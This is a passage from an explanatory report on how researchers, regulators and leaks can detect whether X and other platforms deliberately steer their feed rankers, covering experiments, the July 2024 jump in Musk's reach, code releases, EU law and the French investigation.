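Recording two feeds for the same person helps isolate the ranker's effect. In the table of posts from X above, each participant's tastes and followed accounts were the same in both feeds, so the difference must come from the ranker. However, if the ranker had earlier led people to follow conservative activists, those activists would appear in both feeds, and the comparison would not measure that part of its influence.

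Volunteers also differ from other users, since they have agreed to let researchers watch them. Their browser extensions generally miss what people see on phones. Donated feeds are therefore less useful for estimating how many people see each of two kinds of posts than for showing that a ranker treats them differently.

### Randomised feed experiments

#### Switching X's ranker on and off

To measure how a feed affects people, researchers have to assign it at random. Piccardi's and Stray's teams did this with rankers that researchers had designed. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranker by paying people to use only one of the two feeds that X offers everyone.

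The polling company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023, and 4,965 of them finished the study about seven weeks later. At the start, 76 percent used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two, which made it possible to run two experiments at once:

effect of switching on = average for chronological users moved to the ranked feed − average for those who stayed

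effect of switching off = average for ranked-feed users moved to the chronological feed − average for those who stayed

The results, in percentage points, were very different:

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
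| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That shift is small. A randomly chosen person with the ranked feed would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person without it about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the feed had no effect. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift. Party loyalty and feelings toward the other party did not change measurably.

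#### Why switching off did so little

The experiment on switching off had 3,759 people, about three times as many as the one on switching on, so a lack of participants doesn't explain why it found no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. People who received the ranked feed began following conservative activists they found there. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts made up roughly 24 percent of these people's chronological feeds, compared with 15 percent for those who had never switched. Someone who then turned ranking off would still see the activists' posts. Long-time users of the ranked feed presumably already followed such activists when the study began, so turning ranking off changed little.

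The other possibility is that the two groups differ. People have to choose the chronological feed on X, and those who do are older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the team reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but a trait it didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could still contribute. A cleaner test would randomly assign half of a group of new X users to each feed, then swap the feeds after a few months.

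The experiment is strong evidence that X's ranker moved some opinions to the right in 2023, but it reveals much less about why. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so X was plainly selecting for popularity. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. If so, the shift was drift, which the study can't rule out because it compared X's ranker with no ranker at all. A third group, whose feed was ranked only by engagement, would have shown whether X's lean went beyond what engagement produces.

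#### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiment seemed to show that feeds don't change political attitudes. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and other academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election campaign. The change altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but the study found no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

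On X, too, switching the ranker off had no detectable effect, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Guess and colleagues did not test switching it on, and by 2020 their participants had already built their lists of friends and pages under Facebook's ranker. Gauthier and colleagues cite another set of experiments that fits this account, in which people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarized. Leaving cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the ranker.

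Another problem with the Meta experiment is that it overlapped with emergency measures Meta took around the election, as Bagchi and colleagues showed in a 2024 letter to *Science*. For part of the study, the comparison group was therefore using a temporarily altered ranker. If the measures made the ranked feed calmer, it would have differed less than usual from the chronological feed, and the null result would be weaker evidence about Facebook's normal ranker.

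Random assignment ensures that the two groups of people are alike, but it doesn't stop the company from changing what the ranked group sees halfway through the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have done this without their knowing. They worked without the company's help, which freed them from its influence but meant they relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they kept to the assigned feed. About 85 percent said they did.

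### The jump in Musk's reach in July 2024

An experiment can catch a change to a platform's ranker only if it is running when the change happens, but researchers can test old data for a sudden break. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology and Mark Andrejevic of Monash University ran such a test on Musk's posts during the 2024 presidential campaign. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) collected views, reposts and likes from 1 January to 25 October for Musk and a set of prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson, Donald Trump Jr., Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

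They located the break with CUSUM (cumulative sum), which in its basic form subtracts the overall average from each observation and keeps a running total. Suppose an account's average views per post over eight weeks, in millions, are 4, 5, 4, 5, 10, 11, 10 and 11. The overall average is 7.5, so the running total falls to −12 by the end of the fourth week and then climbs back to zero. The low point marks the break. For Musk, the break came around 13 July, the day he endorsed Trump.

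The next step was to check whether Musk had gained more than the other accounts, using a method called difference-in-differences:

extra gain = (Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before)

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports an extra gain of about 6.4 million views. The percentage increases were:

| | Musk | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
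| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

The figure of 6.4 million probably overstates Musk's advantage, because the method compares gains in views, and a larger account gains more views from the same percentage rise. Before the break, Musk averaged 4.43 million more views than the others. If his views had also grown by 57 percent, the method would still have shown an extra gain of 0.57 × 4.43 million, or about 2.5 million. Percentage growth is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a considerable gap. Musk's views ended up about one and a half times as high as they would have been if they had grown at the same rate as the others' (2.38 ÷ 1.57).

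A further comparison of 56,184 posts from popular Republican and Democratic accounts found a break on 14 July. The Republican accounts gained more views but not significantly more reposts. Iyer considers this much weaker evidence of bias than the result for Musk.

#### The assassination attempt on the same day

On 13 July a gunman shot at Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania. Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards, as Gizmodo pointed out when it covered the study. A break on that date could mean that X changed its ranker, that millions of people opened X to read about the shooting, or both.

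Comparing Musk with other political accounts deals with part of this problem. The shooting increased interest in politics generally, and the rise of 57 percent in the other accounts' views presumably reflects that. But the method assumes that, without interference, Musk's views would have risen in step with theirs. That is doubtful, since he had just turned from a businessman with opinions into one of Trump's most prominent backers. He went on to give more than $100 million to a group campaigning for Trump, and none of the comparison accounts had a change of role like that on the same day. (Harris became a candidate for president eight days later, which would have increased the comparison group's growth and made Musk's lead look smaller.)

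Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be certain without access to X's systems, and that X's limits on researchers restricted the data they could collect. Joe Bak-Coleman, a University of Konstanz researcher whom Iyer quotes, thought the pattern compelling but couldn't tell whether it was intentional or a quirk of the algorithm.

They also argue that Musk's record makes a boost likely, since Twitter's engineers boosted his posts in February 2023. Graham examined data from that episode too, and they appeared to support the claim of a boost, according to ADM+S Centre's *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*. But Platformer also had internal documents and accounts from people inside the company, while the only evidence for July 2024 is the jump. The earlier episode is a good reason to take the suspicion seriously, but it can't show what X did seventeen months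 later.

### Telling an order from drift

When a group of posts or an account suddenly gains reach, the public may have become more interested, the ranker may have drifted, or someone may have ordered a boost. These explanations predict different things:

| What to check | Public interest rose | The ranker drifted | Someone ordered a boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the ranked feed, for equal predicted engagement | Unchanged | Usually unchanged | Higher |
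| Attention on other platforms | Rises too | Need not rise | Need not rise |
| Likes and reposts per view | Hold steady or rise | Hold steady or rise | Fall |
| Who gains | People in the news | Anyone who posts similar things | Named accounts or a chosen side |

Likes and reposts per view are useful because outsiders can calculate them. A ranker that optimizes for engagement shows a post to more people when it predicts that they will react. If the platform orders a post boosted, the post also reaches people the ranker would not have chosen, and fewer of them should like or repost it.

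The published percentages allow a rough version of this check for July 2024. Musk's likes per view rose by about 20 percent (2.86 ÷ 2.38), while those of the other accounts rose by about 46 percent. His reposts per view rose by 42 percent and theirs by 61 percent. Engagement per view rose for both Musk and the other accounts, as it would after a shocking event, but less for Musk. A boost that showed his posts to less interested readers would produce this pattern. The same pattern would also appear if many people who didn't particularly like Musk looked at his posts because he was in the news, so it adds only a little to the case against X.

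Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should count:

new odds of a boost = old odds × (chance of the evidence with a boost ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

An example with invented probabilities shows why a dramatic jump in views can be weak evidence of a boost when there was good reason to expect the jump anyway. Someone starts with even odds that X boosted Musk. They think the jump was 80 percent likely if X had boosted him, and 60 percent likely if it hadn't, because of the shooting and the endorsement. The odds of a boost rise to only 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57 percent. Now suppose that test accounts had recorded X's ranked feed throughout that month, and that Musk's posts had moved up in it far more than equally popular posts by other people in the news. If that was 70 percent likely with a boost and 10 percent likely without one, the odds would rise further to 9.3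 to 1, or about 90 percent.

Even if there were a 90 percent chance that X's ranker had favoured Musk, the chance that someone had ordered it could be lower. Sudden changes can also come from faults. According to MediaPost's *X* (2026), the fault that made replies on X feel like a "battleground" until July 2026 may also have filled feeds with posts from accounts that readers didn't follow. An auditor who saw only the sudden rise in strangers' posts might have suspected a new policy. A fault is unlikely to explain a boost to a single account, however, because it would have to affect the owner and spare other accounts of similar size. The narrower the group that gains, and the more closely it matches someone's interests, the harder it is to blame chance or training. The Markup found that X had slowed links to four rivals but not to a random sample of other sites, and this is therefore stronger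 evidence of an order than any of the election audits.

A lean toward one party is much harder to interpret, because engagement, the supply of posts and users' own habits can all produce it. The lean that Gauthier's team measured on X resembles the one Huszár's team found under different owners, so drift could explain at least part of it. The skew on TikTok remains after every check against public engagement figures, but those checks can't rule out drift based on signals that only TikTok has. Neither the X audit nor the TikTok audit identifies an order to favor a party, and the effect of an order to tilt a whole party's reach slightly would be hard to distinguish from these other causes.

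Auditors could prepare for the next jump in the ranking of an owner's posts by having a few hundred test accounts and volunteers record both the ranked and the chronological feed every day. They could also choose in advance which accounts to compare and publish the statistical test they intend to use. If the owner's posts then climbed in the ranked feed on the day of a major news event, auditors could check the recordings to see whether posts by other people in the same news had climbed too.

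## Detecting steering with published code, legal access and leaked documents

Recordings of feeds can show that a platform owner's posts rose in the ranking. To find out whether someone arranged this, an investigator would want the ranker's code, the lists and models it uses, and the messages of the people who change them. X has published some of this material. European law entitles regulators and researchers to ask for more, and insiders and lawsuits have revealed documents that companies did not mean to release.

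### Four releases of X's code

The March 2023 release exposed things that Twitter had not disclosed. Besides the labels for Musk's posts, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found a "Do Not Amplify" setting that the company's policies apparently didn't mention, and code that seemed to remove links to competitors, perhaps only from strangers' posts. The center saw no sign that the published files were fake. But the trained models, the data and most of the moderation code were missing. Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* that some critics called the release "completely dishonest" for that reason. Twitter had also just raised the price of its data for outside researchers to about $500,000 a year, so they could hardly afford to measure what the ranker did.

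The release also produced false accusations. Some readers concluded from the code that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, but that code belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product. Others announced that they had found the ranking weights, but they were looking at search settings.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements people see, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X published a new version ten days later. PPC Land (2026) found no advertising code, weights, trained model or training data in it, and no earlier versions to compare it with. X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was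 "redacted" and gave the false impression that people could use it for oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, couldn't reproduce the ranker without the model.

In May X added a small trained model with two transformer layers, along with a sample collection of posts about sport. Machine Learning At Scale called the model "a toy" and guessed that the production version was at least ten times larger on every measure. People could now run the system from end to end, but they couldn't use it to find out how X would rank a real post.

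The August release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes X's head of product, Keith Coleman, who told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by what the company was giving away. The codebase now included the weights, the visibility filter and, as Antipov describes, the code that trains and serves the prediction model, Phoenix, with synthetic data for experiments.

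| Release | What it added | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The ranking formula, and statistics on posts by Musk and by each party | Trained models, data, most moderation code |
| January 2026 | The new design, built around a transformer | Weights, trained model, training data, advertising code |
| May 2026 | A small model that anyone can run | Weights, production model, training data |
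| August 2026 | Weights, visibility filter, training code | Production model, real data, prompts, ads auction, some cutoffs and experiment settings |

X has kept this version more up to date than the first. Musk also promised regular updates in 2023, but apart from some edits in the first days, they didn't come. Since August, X has released enough new versions for outsiders to follow individual weights from month to month. By Mick's count, the early December release changed 211 files.

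#### Where a boost could hide

Suppose X's owner wanted his posts favoured again, and engineers did it as they did in 2023, by multiplying his scores. If they put the multiplier in one of the files that X publishes, someone would probably notice within days. They have several quieter options:

- They could add his account to a list that the code consults but doesn't contain.
- They could set the multiplier through an experiment. Antipov notes that some parameters depend on which test group a user is in, so the public file may give only one of several values in use.
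- They could edit the instructions to Grok, which X withholds.
- They could count each like on his posts three times when they train Phoenix. The model would then overestimate everyone's chance of liking them.

The last option leaves the ranking formula and its weights as published. Thickstun told Engadget that decisions inside a neural network are hard to see, even for the engineers who work on it.

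With access to the production model, an auditor could test for this kind of boost. They could take one post, attach the owner's name and then the names of twenty other authors, and compare the predicted likes. Some difference is legitimate, because a reader may like one author more. The comparison should therefore use readers who have never reacted to any of the authors, and authors whose posts do about equally well with such readers. If the owner's name alone raised the prediction by half, X would need to explain why. The small public model can't replace the production model in this test, because it has fewer layers and may not have learned the same things about anyone.

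Onyx Digital Intelligence put X's repository at 370,523 lines and noted that the most widely shared summary came from a Grok bot, so many people learned about the code from an AI system made by the same company. Mick also reads each release with the help of an AI model, but one not made by X. These AI readings are useful leads, but confirming an important claim requires checking the file itself.

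### Proving that the published code is the code that runs

Even if X published all of its code, nobody outside the company could see whether it matched the private copy used to build the programs on X's servers. Several Slashdot readers raised this objection within hours. Onyx Digital Intelligence, which had read the code closely, conceded that without the production model, nobody outside X can confirm that the published code behaves like the live system.

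Signed builds can partly close the gap between the code X publishes and the code it runs. X would set up its software so that anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical program file. Anyone can then calculate the file's hash, a short string that changes if any character of the file changes. A security chip in each server would sign the hash of the program the server has loaded. If the two hashes match, the server is running the published code. Apple built something similar for the servers that handle its AI features, and its phones don't send data to a server whose software isn't in a public log. Without such a chip, a signature from X's engineers would prove who made the program but not that X's servers are running it.

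The same statement could include the hash of the trained model. But a ranker also reads data that changes constantly, such as account labels and experiment settings, and a program that matches the published code would still apply a rigged list.

#### Replaying old feeds

Another method tests the results directly. When X builds a feed, it would save everything that went into it: the reader's history, the candidate posts, the labels, the experiment group and the final order. An auditor would later draw a random sample of these records, run them through the published code with the production model, and see whether the same order comes out. If a fraction f of feeds departs from the published rules, the chance that a sample of n feeds contains none of them is

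(1 − f)ⁿ

If one feed in a thousand breaks the rules, the chance that 3,000 replayed feeds all match is about 5 percent. So if they do all match, an auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than one feed in a thousand breaks the rules. To look for a boost to one account, the auditor should sample only feeds in which that account's posts were candidates, because a general sample could miss a boost that affects few feeds.

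In this test, two posts with almost equal scores may swap places without any steering, because neural networks can give very slightly different results on different machines. More seriously, a company with something to hide could rewrite its records before handing them over. Volunteers' recordings would guard against that. If a browser extension saved what a reader saw at a particular time, the company's record of that request would have to match it, and the company couldn't know in advance which readers were recording.

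A replay also takes the recorded inputs as given. If someone had put an unjustified spam label on the mayor's critics, the code would demote them again and the replay would match the original results. To catch this, an auditor would need to find out why an account is on a list, who put it there and when, and be able to read the launch decisions and question the engineers. The auditor would also need to return unannounced, because a platform can change its ranking quickly. In 2023, Twitter took less than a day to add the boost to Musk's posts.

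#### The audit that Musk promised

In July 2026 Musk said X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and would invite third parties to examine the live system and confirm that it runs the published code, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*. Hutchinson was sceptical because of what had happened to the 2023 promises.

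The August release was a large step toward the first half, with exceptions that included the prompts and the advertising auction. On the second half, there was still no public sign in early December 2026 that any outside reviewer had examined the running system. X had not named a reviewer, set a date or said what the reviewer could see. The scope matters because a reviewer allowed only to compare program files could honestly certify a match without seeing a list of favoured accounts stored in a separate database.

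### "Under the Hood"

X released a tool called "Under the Hood" together with the August code. It lets users download a file of the labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past calendar month and that might have limited who saw them. X says it wants users to be able to find out on their own "whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to a statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026).

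At first X offered it only to randomly selected accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the past month. That left out new accounts, which spam filters probably mistake for spammers most often.

A user whose photograph of a flood stopped reaching strangers could use the file to check whether a spam label was responsible. The file is much less useful for detecting steering, because it shows users only what X did to them. A boost to the owner's posts would appear in nobody's file, and neither would a change in weights. The file probably also omits unlabelled demotions of replies, since Onyx Digital Intelligence found no field for a reply's ranking score in the published service that supplies labels. Its author hadn't seen an actual export and said he would correct the point if the score turned out to be in one.

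Pooled exports could show more than any single one. Suppose 500 of the mayor's critics and 500 of his supporters share their files, and 30 percent of the critics but only 20 percent of the supporters have a label that limits reach. Chance would rarely produce a gap that size, which is almost four times its standard error. But the gap could arise because X treats critics more harshly or because they post more things that break the rules. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing similar posts from both sides, and the files contain only total label counts, not the labels on each post.

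### What the EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose

X chose what to publish and can stop at any time. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, puts duties on every platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

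Platforms have to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some count for more than others (Article 27). A vague list of signals can satisfy readers without telling them much, but it can still be shown to be wrong. If a company listed engagement, recency and who a user follows, and a regulator found a large bonus for the owner's posts, the omission could itself be a violation. The law doesn't require platforms to publish their code or weights. Onyx Digital Intelligence examined whether X broke the law by withholding its prompts and found no breach.

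When a platform restricts a post, it has to give the author a specific statement of reasons. This covers demotion and "shadow banning", which means restricting a post without telling its author. When a platform promotes one author's post, every other author moves down a place, but none of them gets a notice because they haven't been restricted in that sense.

The largest platforms must also assess each year the risks their systems pose to elections, fundamental rights and minors, among other things, and say how they will reduce them. An independent firm then audits their compliance. The published versions of these reports omit confidential passages. The platform writes the assessment, and it chooses and pays the auditor, who has to judge dozens of legal duties in one report. An auditor could come across a list of favoured accounts, but no article of the law directs anyone to look for one.

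#### Data for researchers

Article 40, on data access, is probably the most valuable article for detecting steering. It lets researchers who study risks to the EU collect public data, and lets those vetted by a national regulator request non-public data. Detailed rules for these requests have applied since late October 2025.

With non-public data, a researcher could make a comparison that outsiders couldn't make when Musk's reach jumped in July 2024. For a sample of posts, X could supply the predicted engagement and the position each post received. If Musk's posts ranked higher than others with the same predictions, popularity couldn't explain the difference. If they didn't, the remaining question would be whether the predictions were fair.

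A platform may ask the regulator to amend a data request that would expose trade secrets or make its service less secure, and a request for a ranker's internal scores is an obvious candidate for such an objection. Researchers also have to know what to ask for, and the process is slow enough that the ranker may have changed by the time the data arrives. In August 2026, Onyx Digital Intelligence described the data access system as still being built.

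Whether a user can claim an explanation for a label on a reply also depends on where they live. Someone in France can, but someone in South Africa cannot, because the South African law on automated decisions covers only decisions with legal or substantial effects.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X sold blue checkmarks that could deceive users about whether an account was verified, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and made it too hard for researchers to get public data. None of these violations concerned the order of posts, so the fine is not evidence that X steers its feed, but restricting researchers' access to data can make steering harder for outsiders to detect.

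A separate case covers X's ranker. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and extended them on 26 January 2026 to how X manages the risks of its recommender system, including the move to a ranker based on Grok. That inquiry was still open in August 2026.

In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its algorithms, and a year later it extended the order to the end of 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days*. If someone told engineers to favour an account, the best proof would be the instruction and the record of the change. The order bars X from deleting either, but it covers only what people wrote down.

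The Commission has cases against other platforms too. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. It also objected to how Facebook and Instagram let users report illegal posts and appeal against moderation decisions. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can read the file and respond before any decision.

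Only one of the TikTok cases is about who gets promoted. In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, the Commission began examining whether TikTok had done enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender. The suspected steering came from outsiders, so TikTok is suspected of failing to prevent it rather than of ordering it.

### The French criminal investigation

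Prosecutors in Paris went further than the Commission and investigated possible manipulation of X's ranker as a crime. In January 2025 they received two complaints, one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel, who was worried about a narrowing range of voices and Musk's personal interventions. In July they opened an investigation into whether X, as part of an organised group, had altered the working of a data processing system and fraudulently extracted data from it.

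X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. It said prosecutors had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and that it would not hand them over. It also objected to the experts it believed would study the material, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi. Both had worked on the 2023 crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender, and Chavalarias had campaigned for people to leave X. Panahi told Reuters that he had no part in the investigation.

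X's complaint about Chavalarias was reasonable, whatever other motives the company had. He has publicly urged people to quit the platform, and would have trouble persuading its supporters that he had examined it fairly. But the objection is to the choice of expert, so prosecutors could meet it by appointing someone else, or by having X's own specialists repeat every test, since a replay of recorded feeds gives the same result no matter who runs it.

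The investigation later grew to cover Grok's output, including Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. On 3 February 2026 French police searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews in April. X called the search political theatre.

By August 2026 X had published much of what it had refused to give the prosecutors a year before. It still hadn't published the production model, the account lists or the messages, which a criminal case needs most. Unlike an audit, a search can turn up messages, but the engineers who would have carried out an order probably work in California, where French police have no authority. A search also doesn't prove guilt, and a prosecutor who suspected steering in 2025 may have been looking at the same drift that the election audits couldn't rule out.

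### Leaked and court documents

The firmest evidence of deliberate steering so far has come from people inside the companies. An audit might have found that Musk's posts were everywhere in February 2023, but Platformer's sources could also say who demanded it, what the engineers were threatened with and what code they wrote. TikTok's heated videos carried no label that a test account could have recorded. Only Facebook's own documents could have revealed the changes it decided against, such as the stronger "bad for the world" model, because an unlaunched ranker doesn't affect anyone's feed.

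Lawsuits can force out similar material, since each side may have to give the other its internal documents. Companies usually get the sensitive parts sealed. In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio found that they could read passages that Kentucky had meant to black out in its complaint against TikTok. According to those passages, TikTok had changed its ranker to show fewer people whom it considered unattractive. Auditors with enough videos and raters could in principle have measured this, but hardly anyone would have thought to. TikTok responded that the complaint selected misleading quotations and relied on outdated documents.

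Companies can often give that answer, and it is sometimes right. Lawyers quote the worst sentence in a memo, and whistleblowers copy the files that support their concerns. A slide proposing a change doesn't prove that the company made the change. A court exhibit is therefore stronger evidence when the whole document is public, and stronger still when a witness has had to answer questions about it under oath. Claims in a complaint, like those of the investors who sued over the TikTok deal, haven't been tested in either way.

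Leaked documents also go out of date. Those that Frances Haugen took from Facebook end in 2021, and Meta has since changed its weights, its models and its policy on political posts. They are close to useless for describing what the ranker does today, but they are still good evidence of how the company weighed engagement against other aims, because that depends on incentives that have changed less than the code.

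It is tempting to reason that if a platform were steering, somebody would have talked by now. How good this argument is depends on how many people would have to know. If each of k people has a chance r of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Suppose, for illustration, that r, each person's chance of leaking within a year, is 2 percent. With 80 people, roughly the number Twitter assigned to work on Musk's reach, the chance of a leak within a year is 80 percent. With two people, such as an executive and an employee who can edit a list, it is 4 percent. People who fear for their jobs will be less likely to leak, and those who see a colleague speak out may be more likely to. A long period without leaks is therefore decent evidence that no large team is rigging a feed, but almost no evidence that nobody has changed a few lines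 in a list or a prompt.
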